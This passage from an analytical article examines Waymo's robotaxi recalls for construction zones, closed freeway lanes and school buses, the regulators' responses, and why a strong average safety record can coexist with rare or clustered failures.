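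The interim remedy again limited operation, this time by restricting freeway driving. The permanent remedy changed the driving software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. The slowdown is sensible because it applies even if the car has already entered the zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. All driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, so the permanent remedy left freeways in the ODD.

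The remedy did not eliminate closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) states that Waymo reported eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with the 13 listed for 38 days in spring. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody can tell whether the remedy reduced the rate.

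Two incidents led California's DMV to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets.

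The incident with the police also shows how narrow a remedy can be. In June, Waymo had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when they detect that they might be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280, because the police were holding back freeway traffic, which is a different situation.

Waymo filed a further recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. The permanent remedy is still in development. On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.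 It could hardly have excluded such intersections from the ODD, because an officer can start directing traffic at any junction without notice.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. A city robotaxi service cannot sensibly exclude school buses from its ODD, because one may stop in front of a car at any time. The school bus recall therefore concerns a condition inside the ODD that the cars handled badly.

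Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

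Staying stopped for a school bus and not blocking one are both reasonable rules. They conflict only if the system predicts that a bus with its stop arm out is about to move. The older software had apparently avoided this conflict, and the new release created it without any change to the ODD. Checking the cars' surroundings against the ODD would not have helped, because the ODD allowed everything in them.

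Fleet monitoring helped Waymo detect the problem. On 22 September, it identified a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on too early. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it 56 days after the first known event. By then, the company knew of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions.

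The remedy prevents the system from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped. It changed the driving function but not the ODD. Prediction of this kind usually relies on machine learning, but Waymo does not say whether the August change or the correction involved retraining a network, so it is unclear to what extent a learned function failed.

The August release also does not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May, so at least one probably came before the release. In the case that prompted the federal investigation, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children who were getting off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the lights and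 stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If so, the car lacked information it needed, whereas the recall describes cars that had already responded to the bus.

The school district in Austin, which had documented 19 incidents, proposed a different remedy. It asked Waymo to stop operating when students were commonly being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email published by NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Such a limit would be easy to check with a clock and a map, and would reduce the risk even if nobody understood the cause. It would also stop the service when many people need it, and would not cover buses on school trips at other times. The remedy in the recall filing consists only of software changes.

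In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had completed the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both accounts can be true, especially if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter. It is still unclear whether the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones.

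### How a good safety record can coexist with these failures

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter, 2026). A year earlier, it reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars were safer. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

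A 95% reduction means that Waymo's cars would have about 5 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. This is a strong argument against suspending the whole service over a single defect, since many passengers would travel in human-driven cars instead.

But a rare condition hardly affects such an average. Suppose that 1 mile in 100,000 is on a flooded road, and that on those miles the robotaxis have serious crashes at 1,000 times the average human rate. Over the distance in which human drivers have 100 serious crashes, floods would add

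100 × 0.00001 × 1,000 = 1 crash

The robotaxis would then have 6 crashes instead of 5, and the reduction would be 94% instead of 95%. The published average would therefore barely change even if the cars were extremely dangerous in floods.

Many of the events in the recalls do not affect the comparison. The car in San Antonio was empty, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the closed freeway lanes in autumn. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child might step out, but it adds to the crash count only if the car hits someone.

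The average also depends on which roads it covers. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the company's published comparison as using human benchmarks for surface streets. At least as described there, the comparison is not evidence about freeways, where the construction-zone failures occurred.

A crash rate per mile also cannot show that failures happen together. Of the 13 construction-zone events that Waymo listed, 12 occurred on two days. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so several cars may fail at one badly marked closure in a night. An operator that notices the first car's mistake can limit the damage by closing the road to the rest of the fleet.

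A more useful comparison would look at human drivers and Waymo's cars in the same condition. Waymo moved towards this when it said it believed its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. At the fleet's 2 million miles a week, the 12 citations amount to less than one per million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus.

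California's DMV has taken a similar approach to freeways, where it has banned Waymo's robotaxis. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, it will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, so a better average record on city streets would not be enough.
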